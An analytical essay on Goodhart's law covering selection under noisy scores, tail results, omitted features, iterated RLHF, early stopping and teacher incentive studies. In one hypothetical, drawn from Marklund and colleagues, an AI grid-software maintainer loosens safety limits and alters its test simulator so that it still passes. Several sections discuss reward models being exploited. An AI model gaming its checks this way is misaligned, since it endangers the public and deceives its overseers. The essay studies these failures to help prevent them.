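Suppose the goal value *G* and the error *ξ* each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and are independent, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. If an option scores 4, its goal value and error add up to 4. Because both follow the same curve, each averages 2 among options with that score. A goal value of 2 is still very good, since only about 2% of all options exceed it, but it is half the score.

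The shape of the curve explains the even split. Its height at *x* is proportional to e^(−*x*²/2). For a goal value of 4 and no error, the two heights multiply to e^(−8), while for a goal value of 2 and an error of 2 they multiply to e^(−4), which is about 55 times as large. A fairly high goal value combined with a fairly large error is therefore much more likely here than an extremely high goal value with no error.

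If the two curves have different widths, the expected goal value of an option that scores *m* is

*m* × Var(*G*) ÷ (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With equal variances this is *m* ÷ 2. Comparing more options raises the winner's score and the goal value together, but it also widens the gap between them:

| Options compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average goal value | Average goal value of the truly best option |
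|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A decision-maker who knows this can halve every score. That corrects their expectations but doesn't change their choice, because halving leaves the options in the same order.

The order does change when some scores are noisier than others. A school with 30 pupils has a less reliable average than one with 1,000, so small schools are more likely to appear at the top or bottom of a league table. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), six of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size made no difference. This alone doesn't show that small schools teach better, because noisier averages would also put more of them at the bottom.

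*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the same effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model writes four new versions, tries each on a small set of test questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang picked winners using 16 questions and scored them on several hundred others. The winners kept between 1% and 51% of their lead over the average version, depending on the model and the task. In a later study, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the questions used to choose them than on fresh ones. With 256 questions instead of 16, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

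Most rewrites after the first round made the instructions worse. In theory, a model in this position can get steadily worse while each step is recorded as an improvement. Hu and Tang saw this in exploratory runs, but not in their preregistered runs.

### Rare large errors

So far, harder selection has always found better options. A different kind of error can reverse this. Let *G* be standard normal again, and suppose most scores are exactly right, but one option in a thousand has 10 points added by mistake. Out of a million options, these clear each threshold:

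| Score above | Correct scores | Mistaken scores | Average goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,497 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 22,727 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1,349 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 32 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.0 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes about 94% of the options with correct scores, and raising it from 3 to 4 removes almost 98% of those left. Both changes remove almost none of the mistakes, which mostly score around 10. With a threshold above 5, almost all the selected options have mistaken scores. Bad options are as likely as good ones to have mistaken scores, so the average goal value of the selected options is about 0, the same as for options picked at random. The best threshold is about 2.4, which selects the top 0.8% of scores.

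The overall correlation between score and goal is 0.95 in this example, compared with 0.71 in the earlier one with normal errors, and the proxy with rare mistakes is much better for mild selection. But correlation mostly describes ordinary options, so it may not reveal errors among the extreme ones that strong selection picks. Comparing scores with true goal values for 500 options might not reveal the problem either. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 would have a mistake, in which case the proxy would look perfect.

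A decision-maker who knew about the scoring mistakes would choose an option that scores 5 over one that scores 7, because the 5 is almost certainly correct, while the 7 is almost certainly a mistake for an option with a goal value of −3. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this sort of correction, which uses Bayes' theorem to infer the goal value from the score. It adds that the corrected estimate is trustworthy only if the true process is among the possibilities the decision-maker considered. For example, someone who assumed normally distributed errors would confidently choose the option that scores 7.

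### How the tails decide the outcome

Two sets of mathematical results describe what happens as selection becomes extreme. Both depend on tails, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. One set began as a forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and appeared in its published form in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024). They assume that *G* and *ξ* are independent and that *G* has a finite mean, and they consider everyone who scores above a threshold *t* as *t* increases:

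- If *P*(*ξ* > *t* + 1) ÷ *P*(*ξ* > *t*) approaches 0, and *G* has no upper limit, the average goal value of the selected options grows without limit.
- If *ξ* is subexponential, and *tᵖ* × *P*(*G* > *t*) ÷ *P*(*ξ* > *t*) approaches 0 for some *p* greater than 1, the average goal value of the selected options approaches the average for all options.

An error is subexponential if, as *t* grows, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than *t* approaches twice the chance that a single error exceeds *t*. This means that a huge sum of two such errors almost always comes from one large error. Power laws, in which the chance of exceeding *t* shrinks like 1/*t*³ or another fixed power of 1/*t*, have this property.

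The ratio in the first condition measures how much rarer an error becomes when it has to be one point larger. Suppose one option has a goal value of 1, another has a goal value of 0, and an option must score above 11 to pass. The better option passes if its error is above 10, and the worse one passes if its error is above 11. If errors are standard normal, the better option is about 40,000 times as likely to pass, so extreme selection still strongly favours quality. If errors instead follow the 1/*t*³ law and the threshold is 101, the better option passes with an error above 100 and the worse one with an error above 101, so the better option is only about 3% more likely to pass. This advantage shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

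The tails of the distributions also affect what makes up a high score. With normal distributions, a high scorer tends to have both a fairly high goal value and a fairly large error. With heavy tails, one of the two usually makes up nearly the whole score, and it is more likely to be the one that produces extreme values more often.

Under the assumptions Kwa and colleagues make, selection can't do worse on average than choosing at random, even in the second outcome, which they call "catastrophic". An option with an error of *x* passes if its goal value *G* exceeds *t* − *x*, and a minimum requirement for *G* can't lower the average of *G*, whatever *x* is. Selecting is still wasted effort in this case, and anyone who relied on the scores will be badly disappointed.

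El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also begin with independent errors. They look at the correlation between *M* and *G* within the top fraction *α* of scores, as *α* shrinks. They call the effect weak if this correlation falls to zero and strong if it becomes negative. Their main cases are these, where a power law with exponent *β* has a density proportional to *x*^(−*β*), so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail:

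| Goal | Error | Correlation among top scorers | Average goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls very slowly to 0 | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Exactly 0 once the threshold reaches 1 | Stops rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, *β* > 3 and *β* ≠ 4 | Becomes negative, then returns towards 0 | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 |
| Power law, exponent *γ* > 3 | Power law, *β* > *γ* | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |

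Exponential error is the borderline case between success and failure, because the probability of an error falls by the same factor with each extra point. If the error has rate *λ*, and so an average of 1/*λ*, the average goal value settles at 1 ÷ (1 − e^(−*λ*)) − 1/*λ*. With an average error of 0.1, this is 0.90 for both the top 1% and the top millionth of scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation becomes negative when both tails are power laws and the error has the heavier one (*β* < *γ*). Their formula supports this only when *γ* − *β* is greater than 1. For smaller differences, the constant they describe as positive is negative, so the correlation is positive. The corrected condition matches the one from Kwa and colleagues, whose requirement about *tᵖ* also amounts to *γ* − *β* > 1 for power laws. When the difference is between 0 and 1, errors produce most of the extreme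 scores, but the few options that scored that high on merit are so good that the average goal value still grows without limit.

Correlation is also an imperfect guide to whether selection is worthwhile. In the example with two standard normal curves, the correlation falls from 0.71 among all options to about 0.25 among the top thousandth, yet the average goal value keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, mainly with power-law errors in mind, that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the overall correlation, can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9, this means stopping at about the top half. In the example with rare mistakes, following the rule would mean stopping at the top 32%, although the results keep improving until the top 0.8%. The rule is useful as a warning about heavy tails, but it would be far too cautious as a general policy.

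The theorems describe a limit, which may be far from any threshold people use. For example, the 10-point mistakes are harmless in the limit because no error is larger than 10, and the average goal value does recover to 2.4 above a score of 12. But only 23 options in a million score that high, and all of them are good options that happened to receive a 10-point error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise, fall and second rise in a computer calculation with log-normal errors, though they were unsure how reliable it was.

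Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard in AI training. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, to try to stop it from exploiting errors in its reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no drift and almost no gain in the goal. For example, it could behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and once produce a response with a mistaken reward of 5,000, which would add about 5 to the average. The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a model.

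### When the error depends on the goal

The main objection is that errors are rarely independent of the goal in the cases people worry about. Someone who reviews business plans may judge ordinary ones well and ambitious ones badly. Ambitious plans can also do the most good or harm, so the size of the error is related to the stakes. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes this point about its own model, noting that more complicated plans probably have larger effects and are harder to evaluate. This relationship can also help. A correct mathematical proof, written out formally, is easy to check, so some of the best work in that field has the smallest errors.

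Once the error depends on the goal, selection can do worse than choosing at random. The forum post includes an exercise to find an example in which this happens even though the error averages zero at every goal value. In one solution, every option with a goal value of 0 or more gets a score equal to that value. An option with a goal value of −*a* scores either *a*² or −(*a*² + 2*a*), with equal probability. An option worth −3, for example, scores 9 or −15, which average −3. Suppose goal values are symmetric around 0, and the chance of being more than *x* away from 0 is e^(−*x*). The average goal value is then about 0.7 among options scoring above 1, −1.3 among those above 4, and −3.9 among those above 9. It falls because the worst options have the largest errors and so supply most of the very high scores.

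El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a stronger version, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value. The average goal value of the selected options can still fall without limit if worse options have heavier-tailed errors. An evaluator who checked only the error's average and variance at each goal value would therefore miss the problem.

Even when errors are light-tailed, selecting higher scores may not keep raising the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which *G* is standard normal and the error is normal with a variance of 4 for options with goal values between −1 and 1. All other scores are exact. Nearly every very high score then belongs to a mediocre option with a large error, so the average goal value stays bounded as the threshold rises. If the errors had the same variance for every option, the average would grow without limit. Making the evaluation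 more accurate for the best options therefore makes extreme selection worse, because they lose the large positive errors that would have lifted some of them above the mediocre ones.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how dependence could arise in practice. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose the algorithm's settings underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings, the test result and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting that scored highest on the test, at 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the best setting had a true value of 56,539. They built the simulation to demonstrate this failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are, but it does show that the chosen option's own effects on the world can cause error, which independent noise can't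 represent.

Evidence from reward models also suggests that dependence matters more than heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models and found that the models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set of results was ambiguous and no sample can rule out rarer extremes. If the errors were light-tailed and independent, harder optimisation should keep improving the results, but earlier experiments found that performance eventually declines. Kwa and colleagues think the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad in other ways, and say more research is needed to explain why.

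### Whether AI developers should limit optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply the tail results to general-purpose AI. They argue that any objective developers use will be a proxy, and that training adds further errors because it relies on limited data and never finds the perfect solution. Since no one can express the true goal mathematically, no one can measure the tail of the discrepancy or predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that developers need a "principled limit" on optimisation, without which AI systems could eventually escape human control.

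The paper's most useful addition is its point about training, which implies that writing a better objective would remove only part of the error. The paper contains no new theorem about tails, but it is right that the danger point is hard to find in advance, as the check of 500 options illustrates.

Maier and colleagues go too far when they say that avoiding harm requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. If *G* is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and *ξ* is normal with a standard deviation of 2, the error has the heavier tail, yet an option's expected goal value is still a fifth of its score and rises with it. Their case for treating the harmful outcome as a plausible default is also weakened because not knowing the tails is a reason for caution but isn't evidence that they are heavy. They suggest stopping early to leave a safety margin, but a developer can't tell how large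 the margin is without knowing where the danger begins.

Their stronger argument is that the proxy leaves many dimensions unconstrained, and the discrepancy can grow along any of them. An AI system might then raise its score by sacrificing something that people value but the proxy doesn't count. The error would depend on the goal in that case, so theorems about independent errors can't establish how likely such a sacrifice is or how much harm it would do.

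## What happens to valued things the proxy does not count

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimiser that raises a proxy by taking resources away from things the proxy leaves out. The proxy measures some valued features of the world perfectly and omits the rest, so it has no random error, unlike the noisy scores in the previous section.

A state of the world *s* is a list of features, such as health, leisure and clean air. Its goal value *U(s)* and its cost *C(s)* both rise when any feature rises. Only states with *C(s)* ≤ 0 are possible, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a lowest possible level.

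Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of these four features can sum to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and wellbeing, a total of 18. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers maximise the sum of those two. If the site shifts resources evenly, the total first rises to 20, when all four features are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and wellbeing are at zero.

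### Why uncounted features fall to their minimum

When the proxy reaches its highest possible value, every uncounted feature must be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a counted feature. That would raise the proxy above its highest possible value, which is impossible.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that this proof does not require people to value the counted features. He gives the example of people who care only about *x* but maximise *y* because the two have usually been correlated. If both use the same resources, maximising *y* drives *x* to its minimum, and the correlation disappears.

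The proof assumes that every feature uses up resources. But if healthy workers produce more, a factory manager who maximises output has no reason to let their health fall to its minimum. The result therefore applies to features that compete with the proxy for resources, but not to those that help to raise it.

### A two-feature example

Neth's main example has two features, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. The goal value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

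2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

The best possible state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so people maximise *x* alone. Then *y* ends at 0, which leaves 2^*x* = 19, so *x* ends at about 4.25. Starting from (3, 3), and using up spare resources before cutting *y*, the optimiser could pass through these states:

| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | Goal value |
|---|---|---|
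| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step, but the goal value peaks early and ends well below where it started. Neth calls this pattern proxy failure. The last step lowers *y* by one unit and raises *x* by less than 0.08, but someone who looked only at *x* would record it as progress.

Now suppose people start from (2, 2), with a goal value of 4. Maximising *x* leads to the same final state, but this time the goal value rises to 4.25. People would have done better to stop earlier, but they still end up better off than if they had done nothing.

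Minimising an uncounted feature can even be the best choice. In another of Neth's examples, the goal value is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy is *y*, and *x* + *y* can be at most 5. If *x* can't fall below zero, the best state is *x* = 0 and *y* = 5, which also maximises the proxy. So the theorem alone doesn't show that maximising a proxy does harm. That conclusion also requires a premise about how much the uncounted features matter.

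### Compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the set of states that the available resources allow and that reach at least a given level of goal value. However low that level is, the set must include its boundary and not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or make things worse than the given level. The condition does not take into account the features' lower limits.

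If Compactness holds and an uncounted feature can fall far enough, maximising an incomplete proxy eventually leads to an arbitrarily bad outcome. In the two-feature example, if *y* could fall to −10 instead of 0, *x* would end at 4.32 and the total at −5.68. Allowing *y* to fall further would barely raise *x*, but the total would keep falling.

Neth's first objection is to the proviso. Compactness holds in the two-feature example, but people who start at (2, 2) gain from maximising the proxy, because *y* can't go below zero. The website example is similar. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it meets the conditions of their theorem, but its squared costs rise again once a feature falls below zero, so the loss stops at a total of 14.1 even if diversity and wellbeing have no lower limit.

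The second objection is that Compactness rules out any goal value with a lower limit. If nothing can score below 0, then every feasible state scores at least 0, and the set of feasible states has no lower bound because features can always be lower. But a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If *x* + *y* were converted to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than others, maximising *x* from (3, 3) would still make things worse. Neth adds that unlimited utilities cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

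This objection doesn't refute the theorem, because a guarantee of unlimited harm only makes sense if goal value can fall without limit. But most people who use a proxy want to know whether it will do any harm at all, and Compactness is the wrong condition for that question.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest possible goal value has at least one uncounted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all uncounted features to their minimum, so it can't lead to such a state. The two-feature example meets this condition because its best state has *y* at 3.32.

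Neth describes a university department that measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. Its members could raise that number by submitting many versions of the same paper. Minimal Balance requires only that the best possible department would produce some significant or original work, which is easy to accept. But this condition shows only that the proxy falls short of an ideal, and people may be content with a proxy that improves on what they have now.

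Actual Balance is a stricter condition. It holds if some uncounted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The condition fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), because no state with *y* = 0 has a goal value above 4.25.

Both conditions also require less agreement than Compactness about how to measure value. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others. Whether Compactness holds can depend on the scale used to measure value.

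Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. That presumption is reasonable for something like breathable air, since no amount of economic output would make up for losing it altogether. The presumption is much weaker for a place where things are already bad, or for a feature that people could do without. Actual Balance also comes close to stating the conclusion it supports, because the theorem establishes that the feature will reach its minimum. It is useful because people can judge it one feature at a time, by asking whether anything could compensate for losing that feature.

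All these results describe where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there. In Plott's externality market, for example, the damage that the usual efficiency score ignores was costly well before it reached any physical maximum.

### How much a proxy costs

Let *s\** be the state that maximises the proxy and *s*₀ the starting state. Neth defines two measures of loss:

ideal proxy loss = highest possible *U* − *U*(*s\**)

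actual proxy loss = *U*(*s*₀) − *U*(*s\**).

In the two-feature example, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39, wherever people start. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, which is a gain, from (2, 2). The ideal loss is positive whenever Minimal Balance holds, and the actual loss is positive whenever Actual Balance holds.

Neth uses the ideal loss to decide whether to find out and pursue what people really value. This beats maximising *x* if the effort uses up less than 2.39 in value, but doing nothing may be better still. If the effort uses up 1, people starting from (3, 3) would end up with 6.64 − 1 = 5.64, which is more than the 4.25 they would get from maximising the proxy but less than the 6 they already have.

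### Counting everything with the wrong weights

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the missing features to a proxy may not be enough. The paper studies proxies that rise with every feature people value but trade the features off at the wrong rates. It proves that, when the possible states are bounded, any state in which no feature can rise without another falling is one that some proxy of this kind leads to, however little people like it. In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant using a proxy that counts both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but it gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

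The loss depends heavily on how far the proxy's weights are from the goal's. In Neth's example, maximising 2*x* + *y* instead of *x* + *y* gives a goal value of 6.47, slightly below the best possible 6.64. Maximising 10*x* + *y* gives 5.05, and maximising 19*x* + *y* reduces *y* to zero, just as leaving it out of the proxy would. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that people are likely to end up with one.

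### Changing the proxy along the way

People can change proxies before the one they are using does harm. In Neth's example, maximising *x* from (3, 3) helps at first, so they could switch to maximising *y* once raising *x* further would reduce *y* too much.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a rule for when to switch. They define a feature's sensitivity as the goal value gained from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources it uses. At (4, 2), for example, *y* is four times as sensitive as *x*, so the proxy should now count *y*. They prove that if the optimiser never wastes resources, counting the most sensitive features guarantees an improvement over a short distance. Without that condition, the optimiser could do enormous damage to an uncounted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to turn it off immediately.

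A stronger version of the rule leads to the best possible state. The proxy always counts the most and least sensitive features, and the optimiser keeps all the others constant. The proof of this result also assumes compactness and smooth trade-offs with diminishing returns.

Keeping uncounted features constant can work well even with a single proxy. If people hold *y* at 3 and raise *x* as far as they can, they reach a goal value of 6.58, almost the best possible. But someone has to know what the uncounted features are and notice when they change.

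Neth objects that the switching rule requires people to measure every feature and its effect on the goal, and that anyone who could do this wouldn't need a proxy. The objection is slightly too strong, since it may be easier to judge which feature matters most at the moment than to write down a complete formula for what people value. But the rule can't protect a feature that nobody has thought of.

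AI developers already change their proxies by retraining reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a small language model. In each round, they collected new ratings of the model's latest answers, trained a new reward model on those ratings, and trained the language model to score well on it. A much larger reward model was used in place of human raters and supplied the "true" scores.

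After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the true score below zero. In later rounds, the score stayed positive if the researchers restarted the language model from its original version each time. Pooling the ratings from all rounds worked best. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. When training instead continued from the previous round's model, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Changing the proxy late may therefore not undo the damage.

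An earlier formula also predicts diminishing returns. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) estimated that splitting the same amount of training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds an amount proportional to log *k*. So going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and expected it to fail when rounds are very short.

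Wolf and colleagues defined the right answer as whatever the larger model preferred, so their raters were always right. But human raters can overlook the same feature in every round, and collecting more ratings wouldn't reveal the omission.

### Using several proxies

Using several proxies can protect more features than using one, but only if each feature that matters is measured by at least one of them. Suppose two instruments both measure *x*, with separate random errors. Averaging them gives a better measure of *x*, but maximising the average still drives *y* to zero.

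In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) similarly found that combinations of reward models for language models were harder to exploit than single reward models, especially when the members differed in their earliest training. But some kinds of exploitation survived because all the members made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding more reward models removes independent errors but leaves any shared bias, which determines what the language model learns.

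In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not significantly improve on using only the latest one, although averaging helped more when the reward models were larger.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's preferred remedy is to maximise the best available proxy, stop when the goal starts to decline, and then look for a better proxy. People need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much or which feature is responsible. Starting from (3, 3), they could stop near the goal's peak of 6.58.

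It can be hard to know when to abandon a proxy. The harm may appear only after a delay, when *y* has already fallen a long way. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, so people might abandon a proxy that was helping. With an AI system, people also need to be able to switch it off.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to stop without observing the goal at all. They treat the proxy reward and the true reward as two directions, with an angle between them. At an angle of zero, both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, and a larger angle allows more disagreement. Someone must supply an upper limit *θ* for this angle. Training then stops when

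gain in proxy ÷ change in behaviour < sin(*θ*) × size of the proxy reward.

The proxy usually rises quickly at first and then more slowly as the AI system runs into the limits of what it can do. Once the proxy is rising slowly enough, the next step might lower a true reward that is within *θ* of the proxy. Stopping before that step ensures that no such reward declines.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which a program looks for a goal. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Early stopping prevented every decline, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of the world. That is a large loss when four out of five cases would have had no decline anyway, though it may be worth accepting when a decline would be disastrous. The 19.3% depends on the worlds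 and rewards they chose, so it can't be used to estimate how often proxies fail elsewhere.

The guarantee also depends on *θ*. Developers could estimate it by asking experts to judge some of the system's behaviour, but if the estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection. The estimate could be too low if an expert overlooks a feature the proxy does not count.

### Proxies for very capable agents

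Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's values a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. In their example, an AI system maintains the software for an energy grid, and its proxy rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The proxy improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent system would be much less dangerous because it couldn't make these changes.

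In their model, a designer gives the agent a proxy for the true reward, and the agent, which knows exactly how its environment works, chooses the best plan for raising the proxy. The result sets a minimum for the information the proxy must carry, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ *a*) × [*T* log₂(*T* ÷ *B*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*) ÷ (1 − *B*))].

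Here *T* is the lowest average reward that counts as safe. *B* is slightly above what the agent would achieve by maximising a reward function unrelated to people's values. Each outcome has an average probability, across the environments the agent might face, that a fully informed agent could bring it about, and *a* is the highest of these averages. If *a* is tiny, any single good outcome the designer describes will probably be impossible, so the proxy must contain enough information to identify many alternatives.

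If *T* is 0.5, *B* is 0.01 and *a* is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues reach "prohibitive" amounts by supposing that one outcome could take terabytes to specify and that the agent might need millions or billions of them. But the bracket in the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one is. The requirement is therefore enormous only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or each outcome is extremely hard to attain, and nobody has measured either.

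The theorem has several other assumptions:

- Rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.
- The designer fixes the proxy in advance.
- What people value is unrelated to what the agent can attain.
- Rewards for different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good says nothing about any other.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since people who dislike one blackout will probably dislike another. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and everything in a group has the same reward. Now *a* is the chance of attaining some outcome in a group. They argue that *a* can still be tiny, but their argument assumes that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. If one group is "the power stays on", a capable agent could nearly always attain something in it. Then *a* is close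 to 1, and the theorem shows only that safety needs at least a few bits, though it may need more.

Marklund and colleagues' other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is about agents with limited capability. Before receiving any information, an agent can do no better than choose at random among the plans that look best on average. They then let the agent favour plans with a higher proxy reward, but penalise it for moving away from that random choice. They prove that, however few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of optimisation will do better than the random choice.

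This result assumes that there are finitely many plans and outcomes, and that some plans that look equally good in advance may turn out better than others. A hint about which ones are better can then help, as long as the agent doesn't follow it too far. The gain may be very small, and the theorem gives no method for finding the right proxy or deciding how strongly to optimize for it.

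## How people and AI systems respond to being measured

When a government rewards schools for high test scores, teachers have a reason to spend more time on whatever the test covers. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a system on a score, because the training favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the developers did not intend.

### Why weak incentives can be best

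In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) model an employer who needs a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. The worker spends *t*₁ hours on the measured task and *t*₂ on the other, and earns a fixed wage plus a bonus of *b* for each measured hour. The measurement contains random noise. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus.

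Suppose a teacher is happy to spend 10 hours a week preparing lessons, and working any other total is as bad for the teacher as losing ½(*t*₁ + *t*₂ − 10)² in pay. The hours can go on exam skills (*t*₁) or on getting pupils interested in the subject (*t*₂). Without a bonus, the teacher works 10 hours and doesn't mind how they are split, so the school can ask for five of each. With a bonus, every hour moved to exam skills earns the teacher *b* without adding to the total hours. The teacher therefore cuts *t*₂ to zero and spends 10 + *b* hours on exam skills. If pupils need both kinds of teaching and benefit by *t*₁ × *t*₂, their benefit falls from 25 to 0, however small the bonus. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though a bonus makes the teacher work longer hours and probably raises scores.

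Tasks are rarely so interchangeable. In the more general case, the best bonus is

*b* = (*B*₁ − *kB*₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*²*c*).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more hour on each task is worth to the employer, and *k* is how many hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one. In the denominator, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the variance of the noise, and *c* is how much the bonus must rise to get one more measured hour.

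Suppose there is no noise and an hour on either task is worth 10. If *k* is 0, the best bonus is 10, the full value of the work. If *k* is 0.5, the best bonus falls to 5. If *k* stays at 0.5 but an unmeasured hour is worth 20, the best bonus is zero. Noise justifies a smaller bonus even with a single task, because it makes the worker's income depend on luck. The subtraction in the numerator comes from the second task.

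An employer can change the jobs instead of the bonus. If one person does all the measurable work and another does the rest, the first can have a strong incentive because they have no unmeasured work to neglect.

The case for a fixed wage depends on people doing reasonable work without a bonus. If teachers would otherwise stay at home, even a distorted incentive may be better than none.

### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India

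*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) describes an experiment in 100 rural Kenyan primary schools, where teachers were absent about 20% of the time. For two years, teachers at 50 of the schools, chosen at random, could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their pupils did well in district exams.

In the second year, pupils at the prize schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than other pupils on the district exams. They did no better on exams that carried no prizes. Their teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but held more exam-preparation sessions. The gains disappeared after the prizes ended.

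This is good evidence of a Goodhart effect, because the researchers compared randomly chosen schools and used a second set of exams that no one had a reason to coach for. Pupils did no worse on those other exams, so the results aren't evidence of proxy failure, in which raising the proxy lowers the goal. The teachers seem to have added coaching to their usual work without cutting anything the researchers measured.

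A similar scheme in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had better results. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) found that after two years of bonuses, pupils scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. They also did better in subjects that earned no bonus, possibly because children who read and calculate better learn more in other lessons. If so, the unmeasured benefit in the formula rises with the measured one, and the employer should offer a larger bonus. The tests also included questions that tested understanding of concepts, which are harder to coach for. The harm from rewarding a score therefore depends on what the test covers and what teachers give up to raise the score.

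### The same pattern in brains, firms and evolution

John, Caldwell, McCoy and Braganza argued in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that the same mechanism explains cases as different as school tests and peacocks' tails. Whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, they wrote, a pressure arises that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They call this "proxy failure" even when the proxy remains partly useful, a broader sense of the term than the one used above.

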